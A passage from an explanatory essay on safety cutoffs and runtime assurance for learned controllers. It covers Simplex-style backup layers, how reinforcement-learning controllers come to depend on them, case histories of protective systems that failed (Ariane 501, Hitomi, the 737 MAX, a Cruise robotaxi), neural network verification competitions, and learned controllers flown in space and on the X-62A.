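This may carry over only partly to learned controllers. The escape manoeuvre works the same way whether a person or a network has put the aircraft into a dive, but pilots already try to avoid the ground, so they rarely need rescuing. A learned controller may run into the boundary constantly, and the layer could fail each time.

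More recently, in April 2026, a YFQ-42 uncrewed combat aircraft prototype crashed because of a software fault in its newly designed, high-performance autopilot, the president of its manufacturer told Aviation Week (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Simplex is meant for faults of this kind, but it could have saved the aircraft only if the monitor had caught the fault while there was still enough height to recover.

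Aviation standards have begun to cover such layers. ASTM International, a standards body, based F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft, on the Simplex design. A second edition allowed other kinds of filter as well. Developers can use the standard to seek approval without verifying the main controller to the strictest level.

The standard's design allows several backups side by side, for instance one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of no-fly zones. These can conflict, since pulling up to avoid a hill may take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. One experimental system handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means breaking a less important limit. A single backup that handles all the dangers together finds better escapes, but it costs more to build and is harder to verify, so it loses some of the simplicity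 that justified having a backup.

### Do learned controllers come to depend on the layer?

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. If a safety layer corrects every dangerous action during training, the controller may never learn to avoid danger by itself.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 controllers in simulation (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a small spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. The safety layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer. The researchers trained ten controllers for each combination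 of settings, then ran each one 100 times with the layer and 100 times without it.

They concluded that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the layer. The table shows the share of successful dockings for controllers trained with PPO. "Simulated" means the layer simulated the backup's escape path, and "formula" means it used a recoverable set worked out in advance. Some controllers lost points whenever the layer had to step in.

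| Task | Layer | Penalty for interventions | Success with layer | Success without layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulated | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Simulated | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulated | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking | Formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The first row shows dependence most clearly, because its controllers docked well only while the layer kept correcting them. A penalty narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and with the formula-based layer there was hardly any gap. Even within one row, some controllers became dependent and others did not, though they differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. With ten controllers per row, the exact percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

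Recording the layer's corrected action as though the controller had chosen it did the most damage. Having never experienced the results of their own mistakes, pendulum controllers trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the layer but an average of only 65 without it.

Across the experiments, controllers that trained without a safety layer and were penalized for breaking the limits were consistently among the best. That approach is fine in simulation, where crashes do no damage. For training on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a safety layer and penalizing the controller whenever the layer intervenes.

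Dependence on the layer removes one of two protections, even if the layer stays on during operation. Suppose the layer fails on one mission in a thousand. If the controller would fail without it on one mission in a hundred, both fail together about once in 100,000 missions. If the controller would fail without it on two missions in three, roughly the rate for the controllers in the first row, both fail together about once in 1,500 missions. Engineers can watch for this dependence by recording every intervention, as Auto GCAS does, and by testing the controller in simulation with the layer off.

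Later experiments also found that the layer contributes a good deal to the system's performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication. Removing the layer and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a four-rotor drone, and tripled the drone's deviation from its target state. Because the test removed the override and the penalty together, it cannot show how much of their benefit came from better training and how much from the controller's dependence on the override. In another test, with the waiting time fixed, the layer overrode the pendulum controller on 80.6 percent of steps, so the backup was in effect the main controller.

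Work on ground robots is at an earlier stage. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets out what designers must consider to get stability and safety guarantees when using Simplex with a learned path-following controller. None of these results comes from a spacecraft in orbit, and the few learned controllers that have flown in space are better evidence about how to assure the controller itself than about switching to a simpler one.

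### The same sensors and the same model

Critics can object that the monitor and the backup often rely on the same sensors as the main controller and on the same model of how the machine moves, so an error in either is a common-cause failure. In the spacecraft example, even a small error can carry the craft past its limit. If the rate sensor reads 10 percent low, the monitor receives a rate of 0.45 degrees a second instead of 0.5 and calculates a stopping angle of 20.25 degrees. It switches at 9.75 degrees, and the craft stops at 34.75, almost 5 degrees past the limit. If the sensor is right but the thrusters deliver 20 percent less braking than the model predicts, the craft stops at 36.25 degrees.

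Designers usually plan for the worst credible error. They can calculate the recoverable set with the weakest plausible brake, or require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. This reduces performance because the main controller has less freedom even when nothing is wrong. Assuming a brake 20 percent weaker, for example, lowers the highest rate the monitor can accept at zero angle from 0.55 to 0.49 degrees a second. The guarantee also holds only within the stated range.

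Auto GCAS also checks its inputs, testing whether components are still sending regular signals and whether the data are plausible. If a supporting system has failed, Auto GCAS does not act, because a wrong reading of which way is up could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This avoids a harmful false trip but leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

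Neither a safety margin nor a simpler controller would have helped much with Nauka if Sergei Krikalev was right that its control system was running as though the module had not docked. By a rough estimate, one medium thruster could slow the free-flying module's rotation at about 0.5 degrees per second squared, some hundred times the rate for the whole station. A monitor using the free-flight model would have calculated a stopping angle of about a quarter of a degree instead of 25 degrees, an error too large for any sensible margin to cover. A simpler attitude controller with the same wrong information might well have fired the thrusters too. Like a hardware cutoff, the monitor and the simpler controller would have needed their own source of information about whether the module had docked.

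The backup also has to keep running when the main computer fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the backup or the monitor. Clementine's software time-out failed for the same reason. One remedy is to put the backup and the switching rule on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that does this and watches for malicious software in the main controller as well as for dangerous motion. Sha's list of what engineers must verify includes this separation and proof that the backup always gets to run on time.

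A separate chip still sends its commands through the same valves, so it could not have closed the short-circuited thruster on Gemini 8. If a stuck thruster is as strong as the one the backup uses to brake, the two cancel out and the craft never slows down. The backup therefore needs a second set of thrusters to steer with and inhibits that can shut down the faulty thruster.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance wherever a simple controller would do the whole job, because it adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. By that standard, it was the wrong protection for Nauka in its first hours at the station. The station was already controlling its own attitude, so the module had no need to steer, and closed valves were a safe state. The argument for a backup controller becomes much stronger once the module's thrusters are needed.

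## The case against automatic cutoffs

A cutoff adds new ways for a machine to fail, because the machine also stops when the cutoff breaks or reacts to a bad measurement. These extra stops do only modest harm where a safe state exists, as it did for Nauka in its first hours at the station. The objection to automatic cutoffs applies mainly to machines that have no safe state, or have one only some of the time. A rocket thirty seconds into its climb needs continuous steering, and switching off its guidance equipment destroys it.

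A backup controller can take over the steering, but it is one more device that can fail. In six events, four in spaceflight and two on Earth, protective equipment acted wrongly or left a machine in a bad condition. These events don't all count equally against cutoffs. If the cutoff broke, that is a reason not to have one. If it acted at the wrong moment, engineers can look for a better trigger, and if it left the machine in a dangerous condition, they need to choose a different state for the machine to stop in.

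### The station computers that one wire switched off

On 13 June 2007, all three redundant channels of the central computers on the Russian half of the space station lost power at once. The station could no longer fire its thrusters automatically to hold steady, and its atmosphere control system stopped. A Shuttle was docked and due to leave within days. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which James Oberg based on internal NASA reports, traces the shutdown to a device meant to protect the computers.

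The device monitored the power supply and sent a power-off command to all three units if it detected a surge too strong for the filters. A faulty dehumidifier nearby had been giving off bursts of water vapour, which condensed on the device's connector pins and corroded them. One of the command lines then short-circuited, which had the same effect as a genuine power-off command, even though there was no surge and the computers were healthy.

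If three computers are each out of action 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three are out together one millionth of the time. Adding a shared off switch that wrongly shuts them all down one thousandth of the time makes total outages about a thousand times as common. The shared switch removes most of the benefit of having three computers, just as one timer that can release three inhibits removes most of the benefit of having three inhibits.

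Russian officials also misdiagnosed the false trip at first, blaming "dirty" power from a newly installed solar wing. The crew bypassed the device with jumper cables on two of the computers, and the system was working by the time the Shuttle left on 19 June. The cosmonauts found the corrosion only in the following weeks, by sight and touch, after their instruments had failed to detect it.

Of the six events, this is the strongest evidence against having a cutoff at all, because without the power-off line the corrosion would probably have been harmless. Even so, the cosmonauts removed the jumper cables after installing new computers in August. The cables had left the computers exposed to real surges, so the engineers presumably still wanted the protection.

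### Two healthy thrusters marked as failed

Software on the Russian segment checks the segment's thrusters much as Nauka's software did after launch, by comparing measured rotation with expected rotation. If they differ by more than a set amount, it marks thrusters as failed and switches to others.

On 23 June 2011, during a 180-degree turn to prepare for a cargo ship, the software marked two of Zvezda's thrusters as failed. Tests several days later showed that they were working. The sensor was working too, according to *Unexpected Control Structure Interaction on International Space Station* by Gomez, Platonov and colleagues. It had measured the station's bending as well as its turning.

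The station bent because the thrusters fired in clusters every 8 to 9 seconds, which matched the natural period of a scissor-like motion between its long truss and its pressurised modules. Small pushes built up a large motion, as they do on a playground swing. The loads were often 25 percent higher than engineers had calculated before the flight.

The trigger was at fault because a threshold on rotation could not distinguish a weak thruster from a bending station. The false trip did little harm because the software switched to spare thrusters and the station finished its turn. The vibration had begun to fade before the switch, so the switch did not cause the high loads. A cutoff that shut down every thruster would have left the 450-tonne station drifting partway through its turn.

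The check also missed the real danger, which was strong vibration. Accelerometer records later showed it during at least a dozen large manoeuvres since December 2009, but apparently nobody had noticed the pattern. The engineers eventually restricted the thrusters further, with new software that broke the firings into short pulses. After a pause of more than 2 seconds, the software made the thrusters wait until 16 seconds had passed since the last group of pulses. Gomez and colleagues estimate that this reduced the worst possible load from over four times the design limit to about 1.4 times.

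In January 2010 engineers warned that exhaust from Russian thrusters could overload the station's American solar arrays after just a few firings. The station programme then disabled the automatic handover of attitude control to those thrusters whenever the arrays were tracking the Sun. This is probably the best practical example of the case against automatic protection, because the people responsible for the station judged that a measure meant to protect it could badly damage it. Their decision complicated operations and did not address the bending.

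### Hitomi's safe mode

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, broke up on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the space agency's own inquiry, the satellite was turning very slowly when its protective mode took over and spun it so fast that its solar panels broke off.

The trouble began six hours earlier with a measurement error. Gyroscopes drift slightly, so Hitomi's software used a star camera to estimate the drift and subtract it. After a turn towards a new target, the camera dropped out and left the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour, when the true drift was about 0.3. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. It tried to stop this rotation with the reaction wheels, motor-driven wheels that turn a satellite when they change speed, and so set the satellite turning. The camera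 soon recovered, but the software rejected any camera reading that differed by more than one degree from its own estimate of the satellite's orientation.

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor that could have revealed the error. The satellite's designers left it out of the trigger for safe mode because it measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while Hitomi's normal pointing could take it 30 degrees from the Sun. Using the sensor might have needlessly interrupted observations, which the project wanted to continue. The trigger relied instead on a sun angle calculated by the same software that produced the error.

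Safe mode started only when the wheels had absorbed as much angular momentum as they could hold. It was supposed to use thrusters to turn the panels back towards the Sun, but the thruster settings had been wrong for nearly four weeks. An operator doing the task for the first time had entered negative numbers where the software needed positive ones, and nobody had checked the result in the simulator. As a result, a command to push in the negative direction produced a push in the positive direction, and the thrusters sped up the rotation they were meant to stop. JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up about half an hour later. The agency's structural analysis suggests that the panels would fail at a rotation rate of roughly 150 degrees a second, compared with the satellite's 0.006 before safe mode began. No data came down after the thrusters took over, so this part of the account is based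 on simulation and telescope observations of the debris.

Safe mode put Hitomi in a far worse state than the one it was meant to correct. But removing the one independent measurement from the trigger to avoid unnecessary stops also contributed. Relying on people did not work either. Ground stations received data showing the wrong attitude on each of three passes over those six hours, but nobody corrected it in time.

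Errors can survive in a protective mode because it seldom runs. Hitomi's wrong settings apparently did no harm until the satellite needed them. A relay that has welded shut can go unnoticed in the same way. A proper test of a mode that fires thrusters has to cover the settings as well as the switch.

### Ariane 501 and the guidance units that shut down

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and motion. One was active and the other ran as a spare, with identical hardware and software.

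The error arose in a program that aligned the measuring equipment before launch. The program served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. It converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

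The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The spare unit stopped first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. As it failed, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the air tore the rocket apart.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) blamed both the error and the shutdown rule, concluding that it was "the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal". The rule came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If one unit breaks by chance, it is sensible to shut it down and use the other. But a design error is in both units, so the rule shut down two healthy ones. Restarting them was no help because a unit that has shut down cannot easily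 work out its attitude again in flight.

The trigger was too broad, because any software error could stop the processor, even one in a program the rocket no longer needed. Stopping the processor was also dangerous, because a rocket in flight has no safe state without guidance. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data and that engineers, where possible, confine an error to the task in which it occurs.

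Another automatic stop on the same flight worked as intended. The rocket's self-destruct system triggered about 4 kilometres up, when the boosters pulled away from the main stage. The rocket was already lost, but destroying it at a known point stopped it from flying on out of control. The trigger was a physical break in the links between the stages, which is much harder to confuse with normal flight than a number that is too large.

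### The trim switches on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Boeing 737 MAX has a movable stabiliser on its tail. Changing the stabiliser's angle, which pilots call trimming, means they don't have to push or pull on the control column. An electric motor moves the stabiliser, either at the pilots' command or automatically, and a hand wheel is the backup.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after a Boeing 737 MAX 8 took off from Addis Ababa, a sensor on the left of its nose began to show it meeting the air at an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the one on the right never showed more than 15.3. MCAS, a flight control program that used only one of the sensors, responded to the false reading by trimming the nose down. The first command lasted nine seconds, according to the official Ethiopian inquiry, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

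After a second command, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. The captain agreed, and the switches worked. Six seconds later the recorder captured another nose-down command, but the stabiliser did not move.

However, the switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose-down, and the captain was pulling on the column with 80 pounds of force. About a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working.

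Speed made the wheel harder to turn. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying at 360 to 375 knots, above its limit of 340. Air loads grow roughly with the square of speed, so at 370 knots they were about 2.4 times those at the 238 knots the crew had selected. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a commentary by the French investigation agency BEA, concludes that the excess speed and the uncorrected trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable.

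About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder again showed electric trim commands from the pilots. It records these only when both switches are in the normal position, so somebody must have switched the motor back on, which also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds after the pilots' last trim command, MCAS moved the stabiliser further nose-down. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

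The cutout was manual, so it is not evidence about automatic triggers. It acted on the right fault but left the crew in a state they could not manage. A switch that disconnected only the automatic trim would have let them keep using the motor. But the NTSB found that in October 2018 a Lion Air crew dealt with a similar fault using the runaway stabiliser checklist and finished the flight on manual trim. The outcomes may have differed because of how far the stabiliser had moved and how fast each aircraft was flying.

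Investigators disagree about how much blame the crew deserve. Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing in their report, and French and American investigators criticised them for that, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The BEA accepts that MCAS contributed but also blames inadequate crew actions, including the failure to reduce thrust. Even if the BEA is right, the cutout was safe only if the pilots had first slowed and trimmed the aircraft, which is a lot to require of them with alarms sounding and a heavy pull on the column.

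### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

After a collision, the taxi's software could either keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected that the woman was underneath, so it pulled the car over. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to collisions.

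The car was right to stop at first, and the harm came when it then pulled over. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor scrape in a busy lane but dangerous if someone is under the car, so no single response suits both cases. A device that locked the wheels after every impact would have kept the car from dragging the woman, but it could also leave a damaged car on a railway crossing.

### Stopping in stages

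Defenders of cutoffs can fairly point out that Hitomi and the taxi did harm by moving. A simple device that cut torque to the taxi's wheels would have left the woman where she was, and one that cut power to Hitomi's thrusters would have left the satellite turning at 22 degrees an hour. Hitomi's panels would have drifted away from the Sun and it would eventually have run short of power, but people would have had more time to find the fault. These two accidents are better evidence against complicated protective manoeuvres than against plain cutoffs.

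That reply doesn't work for Ariane or the 737, where switching something off was the problem. Defenders recommend a staged stop there, which begins with the mildest action that might work and escalates only if the fault continues. On Ariane, the first stage could have been to stop the alignment program and leave the rest of the guidance unit running. On the 737, it could have been to disconnect MCAS and let the pilots keep using the trim motor.

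A mild safety stage helps only if something triggers it early enough. Hitomi's designers had included one, a safe hold that used the reaction wheels. JAXA's analysis suggests that a suitable sun sensor could have triggered it in time. The satellite would then have switched to its backup computer and cleared the wrong drift estimate without firing a thruster. But when the trigger was the wheels reaching their momentum limit, the design moved on to the thrusters straight after the first stage.

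Cutting power in stages also takes time. On the earlier estimate of Nauka's acceleration, a cutoff after 60 seconds of firing would have limited the station's turn to 1.1 degrees while the thrusters were on. If the device instead sounded an alarm at 60 seconds and cut the power at 90 unless the crew objected, the station would have turned 2.5 degrees in that time. For the station, that small extra turn would be worth accepting for a chance to catch a false trip. Ariane broke up just over two seconds after its guidance failed, so a staged response there would have had to be automatic and very fast.

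### Voting among sensors

A second reply is to require several sensors to agree before a cutoff acts. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of cases where nothing is wrong and misses 1 percent of real faults. If their errors are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| Rule for acting | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
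| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, designers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third sensor reduces both, because the other two outvote any single faulty sensor. But if 5 percent of the errors come from a cause that affects all three sensors, two-out-of-three voting has an error rate of about 0.08 percent, more than twice the figure in the table.

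The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors. Their readings differed by up to 59 degrees, which should have shown that one was wrong, though not which one. That would have been enough for MCAS, because the aircraft could fly normally without it. When US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020, they required software that compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. An aircraft cannot shut off something it needs all the time, such as its attitude measurement, whenever two sensors disagree.

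The 737 accident also complicates the Ariane board's advice that sensors should keep sending data. The aircraft's faulty sensor did so, and its data contributed to the crash. A sensor's best estimate is useful only if the receiving computer can assess its reliability, either by comparing it with other sensors' data or from a warning sent with it. Ariane's main computer also lacked this ability, since it could not distinguish diagnostic data from measurements.

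Hitomi had enough sensors for a vote. The star camera and the gyroscope-based estimate disagreed, and the software used a fixed rule that favoured the wrong one, though the sun sensor could have broken the tie. Voting would not have helped Ariane, where both units produced the same wrong output, and extra sensors in Zvezda would all have measured the same bending in 2011. A sensor in a different place might have helped more. The station had one near its centre of mass, where the structure bends less, and it gave a steadier reading of the station's rotation. The engineers considered using it to control the thrusters, but their analysis showed no consistent reduction in the loads.

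### Leaving the restart to people

The third reply is that a stopped machine should stay stopped until a person has checked it and reset the cutoff. Under this rule, the Cruise taxi would have stayed still after the collision until somebody had looked underneath it. A remote operator with a poor camera view might have made the same mistake as the software, so the check has to include the place where the danger is.

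A human reset also limits the damage from a false trip if the machine can safely stay stopped. In 2007 the station's crew had days to bypass the faulty device, partly because the docked Shuttle could help keep the station steady. The Ethiopian crew had less than three minutes and had to pull hard on the control column. They could get their trim motor back only by reconnecting the program that had caused the trouble. A reset should therefore be able to restore the useful function without the faulty one. Otherwise, people may have to choose between doing without the useful function and restarting the faulty one, when both are dangerous.

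On Ariane 5, nobody could have reset anything in two seconds. A cutoff with finer stages might have saved the rocket, but only if engineers had foreseen that an error in a program with no use after liftoff could shut down the guidance unit. They had a better chance of catching the error before launch. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, testing the unit with simulated signals from Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the fault.

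## The case for assuring the learned controller itself

Testing Ariane 5's guidance unit on the ground would have exposed a fault that nobody could have fixed in flight. Supporters of controller assurance argue from cases like this that most of the effort should go into the controller. They point out that a cutoff acts only after something has gone wrong and cannot make a poor controller useful. A satellite that shuts down whenever its controller makes a mistake may stay intact, but it won't do its job. Runtime assurance has a similar weakness, as in the pendulum experiment where the safety layer overrode the learned controller on most steps.

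The plan works only if engineers can establish enough about a learned controller before they rely on it.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, including the ones nobody has tested.

Most verifiers push ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between −1 and 1, computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and outputs h₁ + h₂ as a thruster command. Engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 1.5. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier's first upper bound on their sum is 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. h₁ is 0 in the negative half and h₂ is 0 in the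 positive half, so the sum is at most 1 in each, and the property holds over the whole range.

Verification takes a lot of computation because of splitting. Halving the range of each of 12 inputs gives 4,096 pieces, and a hard problem may need far more. The best tools calculate tighter bounds and split only where it helps, but the computation can still grow very quickly with the size of the network and of the input set.

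*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven verifiers on 25 groups of problems. The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, and the properties varied just as widely.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small quadrotor | 275 | The craft is stable throughout a region of states |
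| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system keeps to its safety limits from every certified state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice follows ten rules over set ranges of five inputs |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when some pixels change slightly |

The property verified for the largest network is the weakest, since it covers only small changes to particular pictures. A controller needs a property closer to those in the top two rows, because its designers want to know how it will behave in every state it might reach. Anyone who quotes the 138 million figure as the size of network that engineers can now verify should also state which property was verified.

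Verifiers also produce wrong results. The organisers counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but 55 came from one tool that relies on sampling rather than proof, and the winning tool had none. Because of rounding, some inputs in the competition broke a property on one computer but not on another. A proof about a flight controller should therefore account for the arithmetic of the chip that will run it.

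### Proofs about the controller and the machine together

A controller's command changes how the machine moves, which changes the controller's next input. Engineers therefore need proofs that follow this loop over time, using a model of the machine. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 such problems. Each neural network had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though one had become much faster.

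In one problem, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the one that later steered a real satellite, controls the attitude of a rotating body. Three tools proved in three to seven seconds that the body would stay out of a particular unsafe range of motion. The proof covers three seconds of motion, and starting states that vary by only 0.01 in each of six numbers. Covering every starting state with each number between −1 and 1 would take 200⁶, or 64 trillion, boxes of that size, and one computer would need about six million years to check them at three seconds per box.

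Tools can often use much larger boxes. In one problem, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had starting positions and speeds that could vary by 0.4 in either direction. One tool proved in 33 seconds that the craft would settle at the right height within the problem's five-second span. Another took almost an hour and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces.

A spacecraft docking problem remains unsolved. Its controller was trained with reinforcement learning and must obey a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches its target, similar to the limit in the docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues. The controller seems to behave correctly in simulation, but the range of motion that the verifiers must allow for grows until it is too wide to prove anything. One tool produced a proof after the range of starting speeds was halved.

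Every such proof also depends on its model of the system. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works if it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth tool assumes continuous updates, and the same controller fails under that assumption. A proof about Nauka in free flight would have stopped applying once the module docked.

The tools are also good at finding faults, which may be reason enough to run them. They found a starting state from which an aeroplane controller leaves its safe range, and climb rates at which a collision-avoidance network lets two aircraft come too close.

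### Training under constraints

Engineers can also build safety limits into training, usually with penalties like those in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments. For the satellite InnoCube, whose controller had to stay below 20 degrees a second on each axis, the developers added a penalty of

5 × max(0, |ω| − 10)²

for each axis, where ω is the rate of turn in degrees per second. At 11 degrees a second the penalty is 5 points, and at 20 it is 500. They added another penalty for abrupt changes of command, because the controller might otherwise have learned to avoid the rate penalty by switching rapidly between extremes.

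Penalties make violations rare in training, but a controller can still break the limit in a situation that training did not include, or when the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

But training can make a proof easier to obtain. In a navigation problem, Sasaki and colleagues compared an ordinary controller with one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. Two of the other tools could verify only the set-trained one, which is one of the better arguments for working on the controller itself.

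### Learning assurance in aviation

Under aviation standards for conventional software, developers should trace code back to requirements, but nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has therefore introduced the concept of learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny to the process that produced the weights. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data cover them, and record how they trained the network. They then test the network on data kept out of training, and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

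In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

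This first step is of limited use to anyone who wants a network to control an aircraft's actuators without a person involved. Reinforcement learning also fits poorly with rules about data, because the controller generates its own data by acting in a simulator. Developers would have to show that the simulator covers the operating conditions accurately, which is harder than inspecting a fixed set of examples.

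### Learned controllers that have driven real vehicles

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities built and launched in January 2025. On 30 October 2025 a neural network turned it to a chosen attitude, in what the University of Würzburg called a world first. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained the network entirely in simulation, as they describe in *LeLaR*. The network set the torque of three reaction wheels once a second.

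The satellite's operators let the network run for at most 15 minutes at a time, use less than a third of the wheels' maximum torque, and spin them at no more than about a tenth of their top speed. A separate software module called the Safety Cage compared the satellite's measurements with preset limits. If any measurement exceeded its limit, the module would switch the network off and send no further commands to the actuators until an operator reset the system. Leaving the actuators without commands was safe because InnoCube's solar panels collect enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

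According to the satellite's gyroscopes, the network settled within one degree of its target on every axis in all the reported tests. InnoCube's ordinary controller did so in 5 of 13 manoeuvres, but its designers had never tuned it for that accuracy. The Safety Cage never had to act. It was part of the same attitude-control software as the network and apparently ran on the same small processor, so it was not an independent cutoff in the strict sense. A frozen processor could have disabled both, just as one disabled Clementine's time-out.

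A learned controller had flown inside the space station five months earlier. Astrobee robots are cubes about 30 centimetres wide that use fans to move through the cabin. On 27 May 2025, a network trained by reinforcement learning controlled one of them for about seven minutes, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in their paper on the APIARY experiment. The network chose the force and torque, and the robot's existing software turned these into fan commands. The undocking manoeuvre ended slightly short of its half-metre target but within the accepted margin, according to *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025).

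The first attempt to re-dock failed. When the robot's position error passed a preset threshold, its software returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot had misjudged its position but could not establish the cause. In this test, switching to a simpler controller dealt with a fault that simulation and ground tests had not prevented.

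The X-62A, a US Air Force F-16 modified to fly under experimental control programs, is a much larger and faster example. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 in practice dogfights. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off, but DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so no single version flew for long.

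All three vehicles combined a learned controller with some outside protection. The two space teams consider assurance unfinished. Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification to complement the Safety Cage, and Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees to future research.

### Why testing alone takes 30 million hours

Flight tests are convincing to watch, but they are weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

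e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

A clean record of 300 hours therefore supports a claim of no more than one failure in 100 hours. For a safety function in continuous use, level 3 of the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this by testing takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years on one machine. A thousand machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and a single failure would raise the required testing to about 47 million hours. Level 4 requires ten times as much testing as level 3.

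By this measure, the flights in orbit provide almost no evidence of reliability. If InnoCube's network had run for two hours without failing, which is probably an overestimate, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.5 failures an hour.

The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same and that future conditions resemble the test conditions. Chapin and colleagues see the ability to train new behaviour within minutes or hours as a major benefit of reinforcement learning, but each new version would need its own evidence.

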